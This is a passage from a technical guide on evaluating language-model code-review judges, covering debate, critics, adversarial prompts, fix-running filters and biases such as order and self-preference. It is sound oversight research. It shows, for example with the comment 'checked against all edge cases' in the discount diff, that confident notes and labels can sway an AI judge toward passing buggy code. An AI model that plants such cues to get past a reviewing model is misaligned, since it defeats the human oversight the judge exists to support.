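Jain and colleagues' judges assessed *feedback*, which usually claims that a program contains a certain fault, so accepting bad feedback usually means believing a false claim. Jin and Chen's models assessed the *program* itself, so a model that rejected a correct program was making such a claim. In both studies, the models were too quick to believe that code was faulty.

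This explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it. The tasks also differed in other ways. Every student program was buggy, and the judges saw a corrected version and the test results, so even wrong feedback may have looked plausible. The low share of invalid feedback is a less likely cause, because it affects overall accuracy but doesn't by itself lower the share of invalid feedback that a judge rejects.

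If the explanation is right, a second model that checks the first one's findings may approve false ones as easily as the Singapore judges did, because it has the same job. A hostile prompt may then be more useful if it targets the findings rather than the code.

Most of the models in both studies are now old, and later results are mixed. In the Django experiment, Opus 5.5 rejected few correct patches, but every model accepted many wrong ones, whose faults were probably harder to see than a bug in a short function. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that, even before reading any arguments, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B accepted too many wrong answers, while Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct ones.

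The claim that judges tend to approve is true of some models on some tasks. A team can test its own judge by running it with a neutral prompt on clean and buggy fixtures. If the judge already objects to a quarter of the clean diffs, a prompt that makes it more suspicious will probably make its verdicts worse.

### Is one fault enough?

The second step is logically sound. The claim that `order_total` works covers every possible order, so one wrong total disproves it. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) applies this idea in a program checker that searches for runs that break a written specification. One such run counts as a refutation, and any other outcome, even a clean run, counts as no answer. In another version, a language model guesses an input that will break the code, and the system then has to prove that it does. The system also checks that the guess doesn't contradict its other assumptions,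 because anything can be proved from a contradiction.

But a judge's objection is only a claim that such a fault exists. The claim that the discount code crashes on an empty order would refute the diff if it were true, but it is false. Searching for any one fault also gives the judge many chances to be wrong. If it considers 20 possible faults in a clean diff and has an independent 2% chance of wrongly believing in each, it has a 33% chance of reporting at least one fault that doesn't exist (1 − 0.98²⁰).

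A diff may still have problems even if a hostile judge finds none. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) makes this point about adversarial checks of economic theory, where a claim that survives has withstood only the attacks that someone tried. It also treats the checker's objections as leads to investigate rather than verdicts, because some turn out to be differences in convention or demands for needless generality.

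### Does a hostile judge catch more?

An adversarial judge may well catch more bugs, but any judge can do that by objecting more often. It is more useful to know whether adversarial judging makes it better at telling buggy code from clean code.

Asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict had little benefit on MBPP. When Jin and Chen tried it, the number of buggy programs the model accepted fell from 19 to nearly zero, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451. If the same rates held for 1,000 diffs of which 100 were buggy, asking for all three would catch at most four more bugs and raise about 470 more false alarms.

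This is only indirect evidence about hostile prompts, because none of the three told the model to be hostile. The models also gave their verdict before their explanation, so writing the explanation can't have helped them reach it. A prompt that asks for evidence first might do better. OpenAI's reviewer showed a similar trade-off when its developers asked for more reports.

The effect probably also depends on the model, since Yang and colleagues' request for comprehensive findings helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Claude Opus 5.

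### When models argue before the verdict

Debate began as a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their judges. Its proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so an opponent will reveal the truth. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. On tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, including coding, the results were mixed.

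Code review is usually closer to the second situation, since the judge can read the diff. In *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Elasky and Nakasako tested debate on programming tasks and visual puzzles. In one version, two copies of GPT-5-mini each proposed a solution and argued for it over two rounds. The smaller GPT-5-nano then judged each solution and could rule both right or both wrong.

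On the programming tasks, the judge, GPT-5-nano, accepted 30% of the wrong solutions when it saw only the solutions. It accepted 39% when each model also argued for its own solution without answering the other, a format called *consultancy*, and 90% when the models debated.

Most of the loss of accuracy came from cases where both solutions were wrong. In those cases, the judge gave the right verdict 62% of the time after consultancy but only 11% after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako argue that two confident opponents who answer each other's objections give the impression that one of them must be right. Because they argue about which solution is better, the judge loses sight of the possibility that neither works. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts that the judge gave without a transcript, and 76% of those changes reduced accuracy.

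Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and won one. The one win was on the visual puzzles, with a single solution and a critic, when the debaters wrote four versions of each speech and used the highest-scoring one. The judge was right 80.1% of the time in that comparison, up from 75.0% under consultancy.

Their later study with Goyal used this simpler arrangement, which is also closer to code review. One model proposes a solution, and a critic can agree or disagree with it. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. For three pairs, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions the judge rejected stayed about the same. For the other two pairs, the critic did not significantly change the judge's overall performance.

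In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. Neither was true of the other two pairs. In one of those, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, had checked the answer itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts reviewed when it had no critic, but in only 16–31% when it had one. With only five pairs, and with both conditions failing in the same two, the study can't show how much each condition matters.

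The critic's first message provided the whole benefit, so a team can leave out the rebuttals that follow. On the programming problems, a second model arguing for its own answer didn't help as much as a critic, so the benefit there didn't come only from using more computation.

Debate can also help a team find faulty fixtures. Elasky and Nakasako noticed that debaters often disagreed because a task was ambiguous or its tests were wrong. Of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks, their cleaned-up version dealt with 171 that had broken tests and 208 that had ambiguous specifications. A team could have two models argue about a fixture before adding it to the test, and have an engineer look into any disagreement.

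### Making an accusation carry proof

A model can make an accusation with almost no work, but someone has to check it. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed its bug bounty after AI-generated reports pushed the share of reports confirmed as bugs below 5%. The best remedy is to require the judge to prove its accusation, or at least provide something that's quick to check.

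The easiest safeguard is to require the judge to quote the line of code behind each finding. A program can check that the line exists, which catches findings about code that doesn't. If the judge also quotes the requirement that the code breaks, an invented requirement is easy to spot. But neither quotation proves that the reasoning is right. For example, the false claim about empty orders could quote the comparison with ten correctly.

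A failing test, like the hidden one for the discount bug, is much stronger evidence than a comment, and anyone can run it in seconds. An engineer still has to check that the expected total follows from the task, since a model can write a wrong test as easily as a wrong comment.

The third option is to add a second stage that tries to refute each finding, as DoorDash's reviewer does with the suspected problems from its scout. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested models as a filter for warnings from *static analysers*, programs that look for bugs without running the code. The best method classified 93–94% of the warnings correctly. However, such a filter can't find bugs that the first stage missed, and it may discard real ones.

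A second stage made up only of models can also fail completely. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case where more than 80 agents, including some whose job was to attack the claim, all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security hole. A single experiment showed that the hole didn't exist.

### Running the judge's own fix

Jin and Chen get evidence from a judge that hasn't written a test. When the judge rejects a program and proposes a fix, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement.

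| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accepts the program, since the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accepts the program, since the fix made it worse |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the judge try again, up to twice; if that settles nothing, keeps the original verdict |

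Averaged over the five models, the share of correct programs rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. The average share of buggy programs accepted rose by at most two percentage points on any of the three benchmarks.

A team should expect less from the filter in daily use. The benchmark's tests also determine whether a program is correct, and a reviewer of new code rarely has tests that good. The shop's existing tests cover only orders of five and twenty items. If the judge correctly objected to the discount bug and proposed `>=`, both versions would pass those tests with the same outputs, so the filter would discard the objection. The extra tests would have to include an order of exactly ten items. A safer rule is to let the filter downgrade a finding to a comment, and discard it only when the tests cover the disputed behaviour.

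### Tests that presume the diff is buggy

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversarial approach that Meta has tried on real code changes. A test that passes on the old code and fails on the new signals a possible fault in the change. One method, called "dodgy diff", treats every diff as if it were a deliberately broken version of the old code and has a model write tests that tell the two apart. A second method infers what the change is for and how it could go wrong, creates broken versions with those faults, writes tests that catch them, and runs the tests on the real diff.

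Knowing the purpose of the change helped. The method that inferred the purpose produced a failing test for 7.9% of diffs, using half as many tests as the "dodgy diff" method, which produced one for 4.0%.

These tests prove only that the behaviour changed, which is often what the author wanted. In the discount example, a test that expects twelve items at 100 pence to cost 1,200 passes on the old code and fails on the new, as intended. The method would also miss the discount bug. Ten items cost 1,000 pence before and after the buggy change, so no test of a ten-item order can pass on the old code and fail on the new.

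Meta therefore screened the failing tests with three models, which judged how likely each test was to reveal an unintended change, and with fixed rules based on telltale patterns. One rule discarded tests that failed because they imitated another part of the system incorrectly. Another flagged a true-or-false value that had flipped even though nobody had edited the code that sets it.

The screening reduced the work for human reviewers by about 70%. The model judges were over 98% precise at identifying false alarms, but Becker and colleagues warn against reading much into that. Nearly all the failing tests were false alarms, so a judge that dismissed every one would also have scored well. Becker and colleagues believe the screening lost no real bugs, but they didn't measure this.

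After the screening and a human check, the researchers contacted engineers about 41 changes. Eight (19.5%) contained real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. This low precision was tolerable because the engineers only had to say whether a change in behaviour was intended, which took a few minutes at most. They didn't need to read the test unless the change surprised them. A team can therefore make an adversarial judge more useful by making its false alarms quicker to dismiss, even if its precision stays the same.

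### How to test an adversarial prompt

A fair comparison runs the adversarial prompt and a neutral control prompt on the same buggy and clean fixtures, with the same model, tools and effort. If the adversarial prompt also requires proof, the team should test the neutral prompt with that requirement too. Otherwise it can't tell whether the hostility or the proof requirement made the difference.

Here are invented results for 60 buggy and 60 clean fixtures. The last column assumes that one diff in ten is buggy and that the judge reports one finding per objection.

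| Prompt | Bugs found | False alarms | Precision in daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 36 (60%) | 4 (7%) | 50% |
| Hostile | 45 (75%) | 16 (27%) | 24% |
| Neutral, with a failing test | 34 (57%) | 1 (2%) | 79% |
| Hostile, with a failing test | 42 (70%) | 5 (8%) | 48% |

When neither prompt requires a failing test as proof, the hostile prompt catches 15 more bugs per 1,000 diffs than the neutral one, but it also raises 180 more false alarms. When both require a failing test, the hostile prompt catches about 13 more bugs and raises 60 more false alarms. A team that wants comments for a human reviewer might accept the extra false alarms, while a team that blocks merges might prefer the neutral prompt with a failing test, even though it misses more bugs.

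The explanation rule matters especially here, because a judge that often invents objections to clean diffs will also invent objections to some buggy ones. Suppose a judge correctly identifies 60% of bugs with either prompt, but the hostile prompt raises its rate of baseless objections from 7% to 27%. If any objection counts, its detection rate appears to rise from 63% to 71%, even though it finds no more bugs.

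Each prompt also needs several runs. In Jin and Chen's main comparison, Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected 36.0% of the correct HumanEval programs. When they measured the same prompt again as the baseline for their filter, the model rejected 46.0%. That 10-point difference is as large as the difference between their simplest and longest prompts for the same model and benchmark. If a debate or a second stage uses three model calls, the control should also get three, for example two neutral reviews and a final decision. Otherwise the team may credit the argument for gains that came from the extra computation.

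## Biases of judges and errors they share with the author

A judge is *biased* if its verdict depends on something that doesn't affect whether the code is correct, such as a confident comment or the author's name. A team can test for a bias by changing only that feature and checking whether the verdict changes.

For the discount diff, the team could add one comment to the buggy version:

```diff
 def order_total(prices):
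     """Return the total for an order, in pence."""
-    return sum(prices)
+    total = sum(prices)
+    # Refined version, checked against all edge cases.
+    if len(prices) > 10:
+        total = total * 90 // 100
+    return total
```

The comment doesn't change how the program behaves, so a judge that objects to the diff without the comment should also object to it with the comment. The team should add the comment to the clean twin too. If the comment makes the judge more lenient towards both, testing only on clean fixtures would show fewer false alarms, and the comment would seem to have improved the judge.

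Verdicts vary between runs, so comparing a judge's verdicts on a single diff with and without the comment proves little. Suppose a judge objects to 34 of 40 buggy diffs without the comment and 26 with it, dropping nine objections and adding one. By McNemar's test, a split at least that uneven would occur only 2.1% of the time if the comment had no effect.

The feature also has to be irrelevant. A comment saying that the discount starts at eleven items is evidence about the requirement, so a judge should consider it. Even ordinary comments can help a judge. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on picking the correct one of two programs. Removing the comments lowered the average accuracy of 12 judges from 70.3% to 69.3%, though Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better without them. Stripping comments therefore removes one source of bias but slightly reduces accuracy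 on average.

### Order and presentation

Jiang and colleagues built 5,352 pairs from programming-contest problems. Each pair has a correct and an incorrect program, repair or unit test. Each of their 26 judges had an average accuracy between 52.9% and 82.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to pick the second answer on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B judged programs more accurately when the correct one came first, but repairs more accurately when the correct one came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge, was the least sensitive to order.

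*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no order effect in five judges of general answers. When the two answers were identical, the judges chose the first at most four percentage points more often than the second. These judges could declare a tie, while most judges in CodeJudgeBench had to choose even when they couldn't tell which program was right. That probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results.

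*Bias in the Loop* used the CodeJudgeBench pairs to test other cues. Its prompts added notes about the answers but left the code unchanged. One note called the first answer "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second an unrefined draft. The table gives the accuracy of a small judge, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, at choosing between programs.

| Note about the first program | First program is correct | Second program is correct |
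|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Has a confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| Is a refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% |
| Is long and highly detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% |

With the note about tone, the judge chose the first program about 92% of the time, whichever was correct. It was already a poor judge without a note, averaging 53% accuracy over the two orders.

The better of the two small judges, Qwen3-4B, showed the same effect to a lesser degree. The "refined" note raised its accuracy from 67.5% to 76.7% when the note described the correct program and lowered it from 75.4% to 65.5% when the note described the wrong one. The average over both cases barely changed, from 71.5% to 71.1%, so a team that reported only the average would miss the bias.

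A stronger judge, identified only as "GPT", was also sensitive to the notes, mainly on hard cases. When the "refined" note described the correct repair, GPT's accuracy rose from 65.8% to 84.4% on hard repairs but hardly changed from 97% on easy ones. The study tested GPT only with the favourable note on the correct answer, so it's unclear whether GPT judged better or just followed the note. The results for the small judges suggest that it followed the note. If so, presentation matters most for subtle bugs, where the judge has the least other evidence.

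The notes in *Bias in the Loop* only describe the answers, so the "long and detailed" note doesn't show how judges react to actually longer text. Soumik tested that with padded answers. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models preferred the longer version, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. Whether an instruction to ignore length is useful could therefore depend on the judge.

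Formatting had a larger effect in the same study. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges strongly preferred the one with headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four judges chose the formatted answer 73–97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average.

### Which biases affect a verdict on one diff

A judge that reviews one diff at a time can't be biased by the order of answers, but it still reads the comments, the description and often the author's name, any of which could bias it.

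| Feature | Comparing two answers | Judging one diff | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | Affects code judges | Does not apply | Swap the answers |
| Claims of quality | Affect code judges | Plausible | Add the claim to both twins |
| Length and formatting | Affect judges of general answers | Plausible | Reformat the change description |
| Label naming the judge as the author | Small, mixed effects on code judges | Affects ratings of single texts | Change only the label |

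"Plausible" here means that the studies in this section didn't measure the effect. *Bias in the Loop* tested only comparisons, so its percentages don't predict how often a flattering comment would get a single diff past a judge. In those comparisons, a note telling the judge that its own model family had written the first answer had mostly small effects, and their direction varied by task.

Judging answers separately can produce many ties. When Jiang and colleagues had ten models score each program alone from 1 to 5, the correct and the incorrect program received the same score in 37–60% of pairs. A judge's accuracy in comparisons is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will do as a gate, where it sees only one program.

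### Three reasons a judge may favour its own work

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own model's output. This preference is a bias if it arises because the text is familiar or because a label says that the judge wrote it, but it is correct if the output is better.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to control for quality when measuring self-preference. They had 20 models answer 100 general questions, and two other models scored every answer out of ten. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then chose twice between its own answer and an equally good one by another model, with the order reversed the second time. Its own answer counted as preferred only if the model chose it both times.

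Yang, Hu and colleagues found that Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat preferred its own answer in 74.1% of pairs. As a baseline, they gave it pairs of answers by other models, and it preferred the one they had designated beforehand 43.4% of the time. They measure self-preference as the difference, which here is 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias, preferring its own answer in only 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. On average, the 20 models favoured their own answers by less than two percentage points.

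These figures don't perfectly separate familiarity from quality. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point limit, so some "equal" answers were probably not equal. The baseline also corrects for less than Yang, Hu and colleagues claim. By definition, it includes every pair of other models' answers in both directions, so it should equal about half the share of pairs on which the judge sticks to one answer. That corrects for order effects, but not for a judge's preference for a style it also uses. A judge that prefers bullet points and writes with them would appear to favour itself, even if it favoured any answer with bullet points.

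In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of writing style by having ten models choose from ready-made sentences. Each model repeatedly picked 20 story elements from the same list of 200. All ten models then rated every selection from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made it.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. The average fell to 0.003 points when they left out two judges that gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores.

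Labels had a much clearer effect. Chae and colleagues took selections that a judge had rated about equally and described each one as either "your own selection" or another language model's, whether or not that was true. Ratings were 0.43 points higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label, while the selection's true source had no significant effect. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so by raising its ratings for work labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 by lowering its ratings for work labelled as another model's.

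The two studies' results are compatible. On average, models barely favour their own unlabelled work, but individual models may strongly favour or disfavour theirs, so a team has to test the judge it plans to use.

Neither study provides much evidence about code. Only three of the 100 questions in the study by Yang, Hu and colleagues asked for code, and Chae and colleagues note that labels may matter less where answers are verifiably right or wrong. In a second experiment, on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of ten but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

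The label test is easy to run on diffs. The team shows the judge each fixture twice, once naming the judge's model as the author and once naming another model. If the verdicts differ, the team should hide the author's name and start every review in a new session, because coding agents often sign their commits and a judge that continues the author's session can see that it wrote the code.

### When the judge makes the author's mistake

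A judge may also pass its own model's bugs without favouring them. Suppose the shop's `prices` list has one entry per product and stores quantities elsewhere. An author model that assumes one entry per item will write a discount rule that fails for an order of ten identical mugs, even if it uses `>=`. A judge that makes the same assumption will pass the rule. This is a *shared error*, and hiding the author's name won't prevent it.

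Shared errors also weaken a second judge. If two judges each miss 10% of bugs and their misses are independent, both miss 10% × 10% = 1%. If the correlation between their misses is *r*, then

share that both miss = 0.1² + *r* × 0.1 × 0.9.

| Correlation | Bugs that both miss | Of the first judge's misses, share that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82% |
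| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

If two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, about the average among Kohli's nine judges, the second judge would catch only about half of the bugs that the first one missed. The errors of some Claude models in Apollo's test were about twice as strongly correlated.

A judge can miss bugs that come from misunderstandings it shares with the author model. Suppose a judge finds 90% of injected bugs, but a fifth of the author model's own bugs come from shared misunderstandings. If the judge misses all of those and finds 90% of the rest, it will catch only 72% of the author model's bugs. Injected bugs won't reveal this, because whoever inserted them did so on purpose. The team needs fixtures with bugs that the author model wrote by accident.

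The clearest recent evidence of shared errors comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). Rao and Callison-Burch had models grade essays, chat replies and other texts against written criteria, then compared the grades with human ones. On all seven sets of texts with graded scales, the models agreed with each other more than with people. On the HelpSteer2 chat replies, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between models and 0.31 between models and people.

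Rao and Callison-Burch also examined 84 mistakes that the model Jev made with high confidence. Unlike an ordinary language model, Jev returns only a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. Three ordinary models still gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). Rao and Callison-Burch calculated that the rate would have been 50.3% if the errors were independent, based on how often each model gave that answer in comparable cases.

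Some of these "errors" may be disagreements about the rules. The human graders had instructions that the models never saw, so the models could have agreed with each other simply because they all lacked those instructions. Similarly, in code review, every judge may pass a diff that breaks a requirement the team knows but hasn't written down.

Choosing a more capable judge may not reduce shared errors. Rao and Callison-Burch cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. In Rao and Callison-Burch's own study, more expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's confident errors 94.8% of the time.

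### Should the judge come from another model family?

The evidence that judges generally favour their own model family is weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged its own answers more harshly than other models'. When Soumik had five judges compare answers by Gemini and Claude, the judges didn't consistently favour their own family. Teams are often advised to take the judge from a different company than the author model, which should still reduce familiarity and perhaps some shared errors.

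Jiang and colleagues report the accuracy of several judges on code written by three models. The judges compare pairs of programs by the same author model, so a general preference for that model's code can't favor either program. But a judge that shares the author's misunderstandings should do unusually badly on that author's code.

| Judge | On Gemini 2.5 Pro's code | On Gemini 2.5 Flash's code | On Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code |
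|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 judges | 62.1% | 69.3% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.9% | 82.8% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.1% | 69.7% | 86.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.3% | 66.2% | 73.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% |

The judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were much less accurate on Gemini 2.5 Pro's code than on Claude's. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average by about 11 points on both, so there is no sign that it was especially likely to miss its own mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results do fit the theory that judges tend to miss their own mistakes, since it was six points below average on its own code and only one point below on Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did relatively worse on Gemini's code than on Claude's, but Claude 4 Sonnet did not do relatively worse on its predecessor's code.

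The author's explanations may matter more than the code itself. When the judges saw Gemini 2.5 Pro's full replies instead of just the programs, ten of the 12 became more accurate at judging them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's own accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.9%, the largest drop, and Claude 4 Sonnet overtook it with 72.3%. Perhaps Gemini's own explanations swayed its verdicts too much. The drop is only about 15 verdicts out of 512, so the evidence is weak, but a team could easily test its judge with and without the author's explanation.

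Choosing a second judge by its model family is therefore a reasonable guess when a team has no data, but it is a poor substitute for measuring which bugs both judges miss. Suppose the current judge misses 10 of the author model's 100 known bugs. A second judge from the same family misses 12, including 4 that the current judge also misses. One from another family misses only 10, but the current judge also misses 7 of them. If any objection stops a diff, the same-family pair lets through 4 bugs and the mixed pair lets through 7.

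### What mitigation achieves

Some biases have simple remedies. Reviewing each diff alone avoids bias from the order of answers, and hiding the author's name keeps it from influencing the judge. When a team has to compare two answers, it can run the comparison in both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts differ.

Soumik compared nine strategies on 400 pairs of general answers, using human preferences as the standard. In the best one, the judge wrote an analysis and gave scores on five criteria before its verdict, then repeated the comparison with the answers swapped. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. With this strategy, Flash reached 71.0% agreement at about $0.001 per comparison, while Claude reached 69.5% at about $0.015. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed only small gains that could be due to chance.

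Reduced bias may not explain all of these gains. The order effect was already tiny, and a strategy that declares more ties will agree with people more often if they also called many pairs ties. Agreement with human preferences is also a weaker standard than a failing test, so a team would have to repeat the comparison on its own fixtures to know whether its judge finds more bugs.

Self-preference is harder to remove by changing the prompt. Yang, Hu and colleagues took four models that strongly favoured their own answers and had them compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The majority of the five choices decided the winner. The idea is that a familiar style is less likely to sway a judge when it has to choose the more accurate answer. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but most of that came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, where it fell by 69.9%, which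 implies an average reduction below 20% for the other three. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first, without the separate comparisons, sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

None of these strategies gives the judge knowledge it lacks, so they can't be expected to fix shared errors. Extra thinking didn't help in the study by Rao and Callison-Burch either, where the three ordinary models repeated 97.2% of Jev's confident errors at high reasoning effort. A team can do more by adding the missing information, such as telling the judge that `prices` has one entry per product. Running the code also helps, unless a model with the same misunderstanding wrote the test. A model that thinks the list has one entry per item will write a test with ten entries, and the faulty discount will pass. A person who knows how the shop stores its orders would test ten identical mugs, which would expose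 the fault.

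## What a passed test leaves unknown

Suppose a judge has met every pass bar on fixtures that nobody used for tuning. To conclude that the team can rely on it in daily review, the team has to assume four more things:

1. Daily work resembles the fixtures.
2. The reference labels are right.
3. The author model doesn't adapt to the judge.
4. People use the verdicts as the team intended.

Any of these can be false while the judge's score on the fixtures stays as high as ever.

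### When daily work changes

Aging fixtures are not the only reason to retest a judge, even one that passed only last month. A new author model makes different mistakes, so the judge's old detection rate may not apply. A change to the codebase can hide bugs that used to be visible. If the shop moves its pricing rules to a separate service, for example, a diff no longer shows both the rule and the line that breaks it.

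A new version of the judge can give different verdicts even if it is better overall. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that when the judge model changes, scores for single answers are likely to fluctuate more than comparisons between two answers. This applies to code reviewers, which usually assess one diff at a time. The team should record the exact version it tested and rerun a small set of fixtures whenever that version changes.

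Complaints won't reveal most of these problems. Suppose the judge from the first precision example reviews 1,000 diffs in a month, catching 90 of the 100 bugs and raising 90 false alarms. The team then switches to an author model that writes just as many bugs, but subtler ones, and the judge catches only 60% of them.

| | Old author model | New author model |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs caught | 90 | 60 |
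| Bugs missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 90 | 90 |
| All objections | 180 | 150 |

Four times as many bugs now get through, so there are fewer objections, which makes it look as if the new model writes better code. Engineers complain about false alarms, but there are as many of those as before, and nobody complains about a missed bug until it causes trouble.

The team therefore has to check a random sample of passes as well as objections. A sample of 100 passes would contain about one bug with the old author model and about five with the new one. One month's sample is limited evidence, though, because if the judge had missed 22 bugs among 820 passes, a sample of 100 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time.

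A judge may also be better on some parts of the code than on others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that uneven performance can bias estimates, and its method allows different error rates for different groups of cases. A team can sample risky code more heavily, as long as it weights the results afterwards. Suppose 120 of the 820 passed diffs touch payments. An engineer checks 60 of those and finds three bugs, then checks 40 of the other 700 and finds one. Each payment diff checked stands for two diffs and each of the others for 17.5, so the estimate is 3 × 2 + 1 × 17.5, or about 24 missed bugs. Treating the 100 diffs as a single random sample would give 33.

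The engineer will miss some bugs too, as second raters without a critique probably did in the CriticGPT study. To measure this, the team can mix a few diffs with known bugs into the sample. If the engineer finds half of the known bugs, the true number of missed bugs is probably about twice the estimate.

These checks also provide new error rates for the formula that turns flags into a fault rate. But Lee and colleagues show that a judge that has become much worse needs a larger labelled sample than before.

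### When nobody knows the right answer

A failing test shows that the discount code is wrong, but tests can't establish whether a new module will be easy to change in two years or whether an unusual encryption scheme has an undiscovered flaw. If the team's engineers can't tell either, the reference label is a guess, and a judge that agrees with it may only be guessing in the same way.

Expert panels are the usual solution, but they are hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on executive decisions, recommends human evaluation for open-ended work and describes its drawbacks. Another group of experts would give different numbers. Once the original experts are no longer available, adding a newer model means repeating the whole study.

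Models often judge what tests leave unknown. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) argues against giving a model the final say, based on several months of running systems that rewrite their own prompts. Yet in Wahi's code-quality test, senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 code directories. A model tuned to match them scored the other 39, because the alternative was to have no benchmark.

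### How many labels can a judge save?

A more careful approach is to have people label a small random sample, let the judge assess everything, and use the sample to correct the judge's total:

estimate = judge's average over all diffs + average of (truth − judge's verdict) over the labelled diffs.

In the example with the old author model, the judge passes 82% of the diffs, but 90% are correct. On a large enough labelled sample, the average gap would be about eight points, and adding it to 82% gives the true share of correct diffs.

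Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, even with unlimited judging, a team needs at least 1 − *ρ*² times as many labels as it would without a judge, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If the judge is right no more often than the author model, *ρ*² can't exceed one half, so the judge can save at most half the labels.

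In the example, the judge assesses 90% of the diffs correctly, and the author model writes 90% of them correctly. This gives a *ρ*² of 0.39, so 61 labels with the judge are as useful as 100 without it. A judge that caught 99% of the bugs and objected to 1% of the clean diffs would have a *ρ*² of 0.90, and about 10 labels with it would be as useful as 100 without it. The limit of one half doesn't apply to that judge because it is much more accurate than the author model.

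High agreement with the truth doesn't by itself make a judge's labels useful. If one in ten diffs is faulty, a judge that flags one in ten at random will agree with the truth 82% of the time and give the right fault rate on average, but its labels will have zero correlation with the truth.

The proof assumes that:

- every verdict and every label is a yes or a no
- the correction is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average
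- people label a random sample
- judging the work is about as hard as doing it, so the two accuracies are comparable.

Dorner and colleagues relax some of these assumptions. For the correction above with the best weighting, the limit also holds when the judge gives a probability instead of a yes or no. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the author model can save up to three quarters of the labels. Running a test is much easier than writing the code, so a team with a good test can do better than the limit suggests. The limit applies to estimating an author model's overall score, not to how many bugs a judge can catch in review.

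The savings in practice were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, yes-or-no verdicts from the best models of 2024 saved more than half the labels only when the model being graded was the far weaker Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 saved less than half when it graded Llama 3 70B, even though that model was also weaker. Those models are old, but the same mathematics applies to newer ones.

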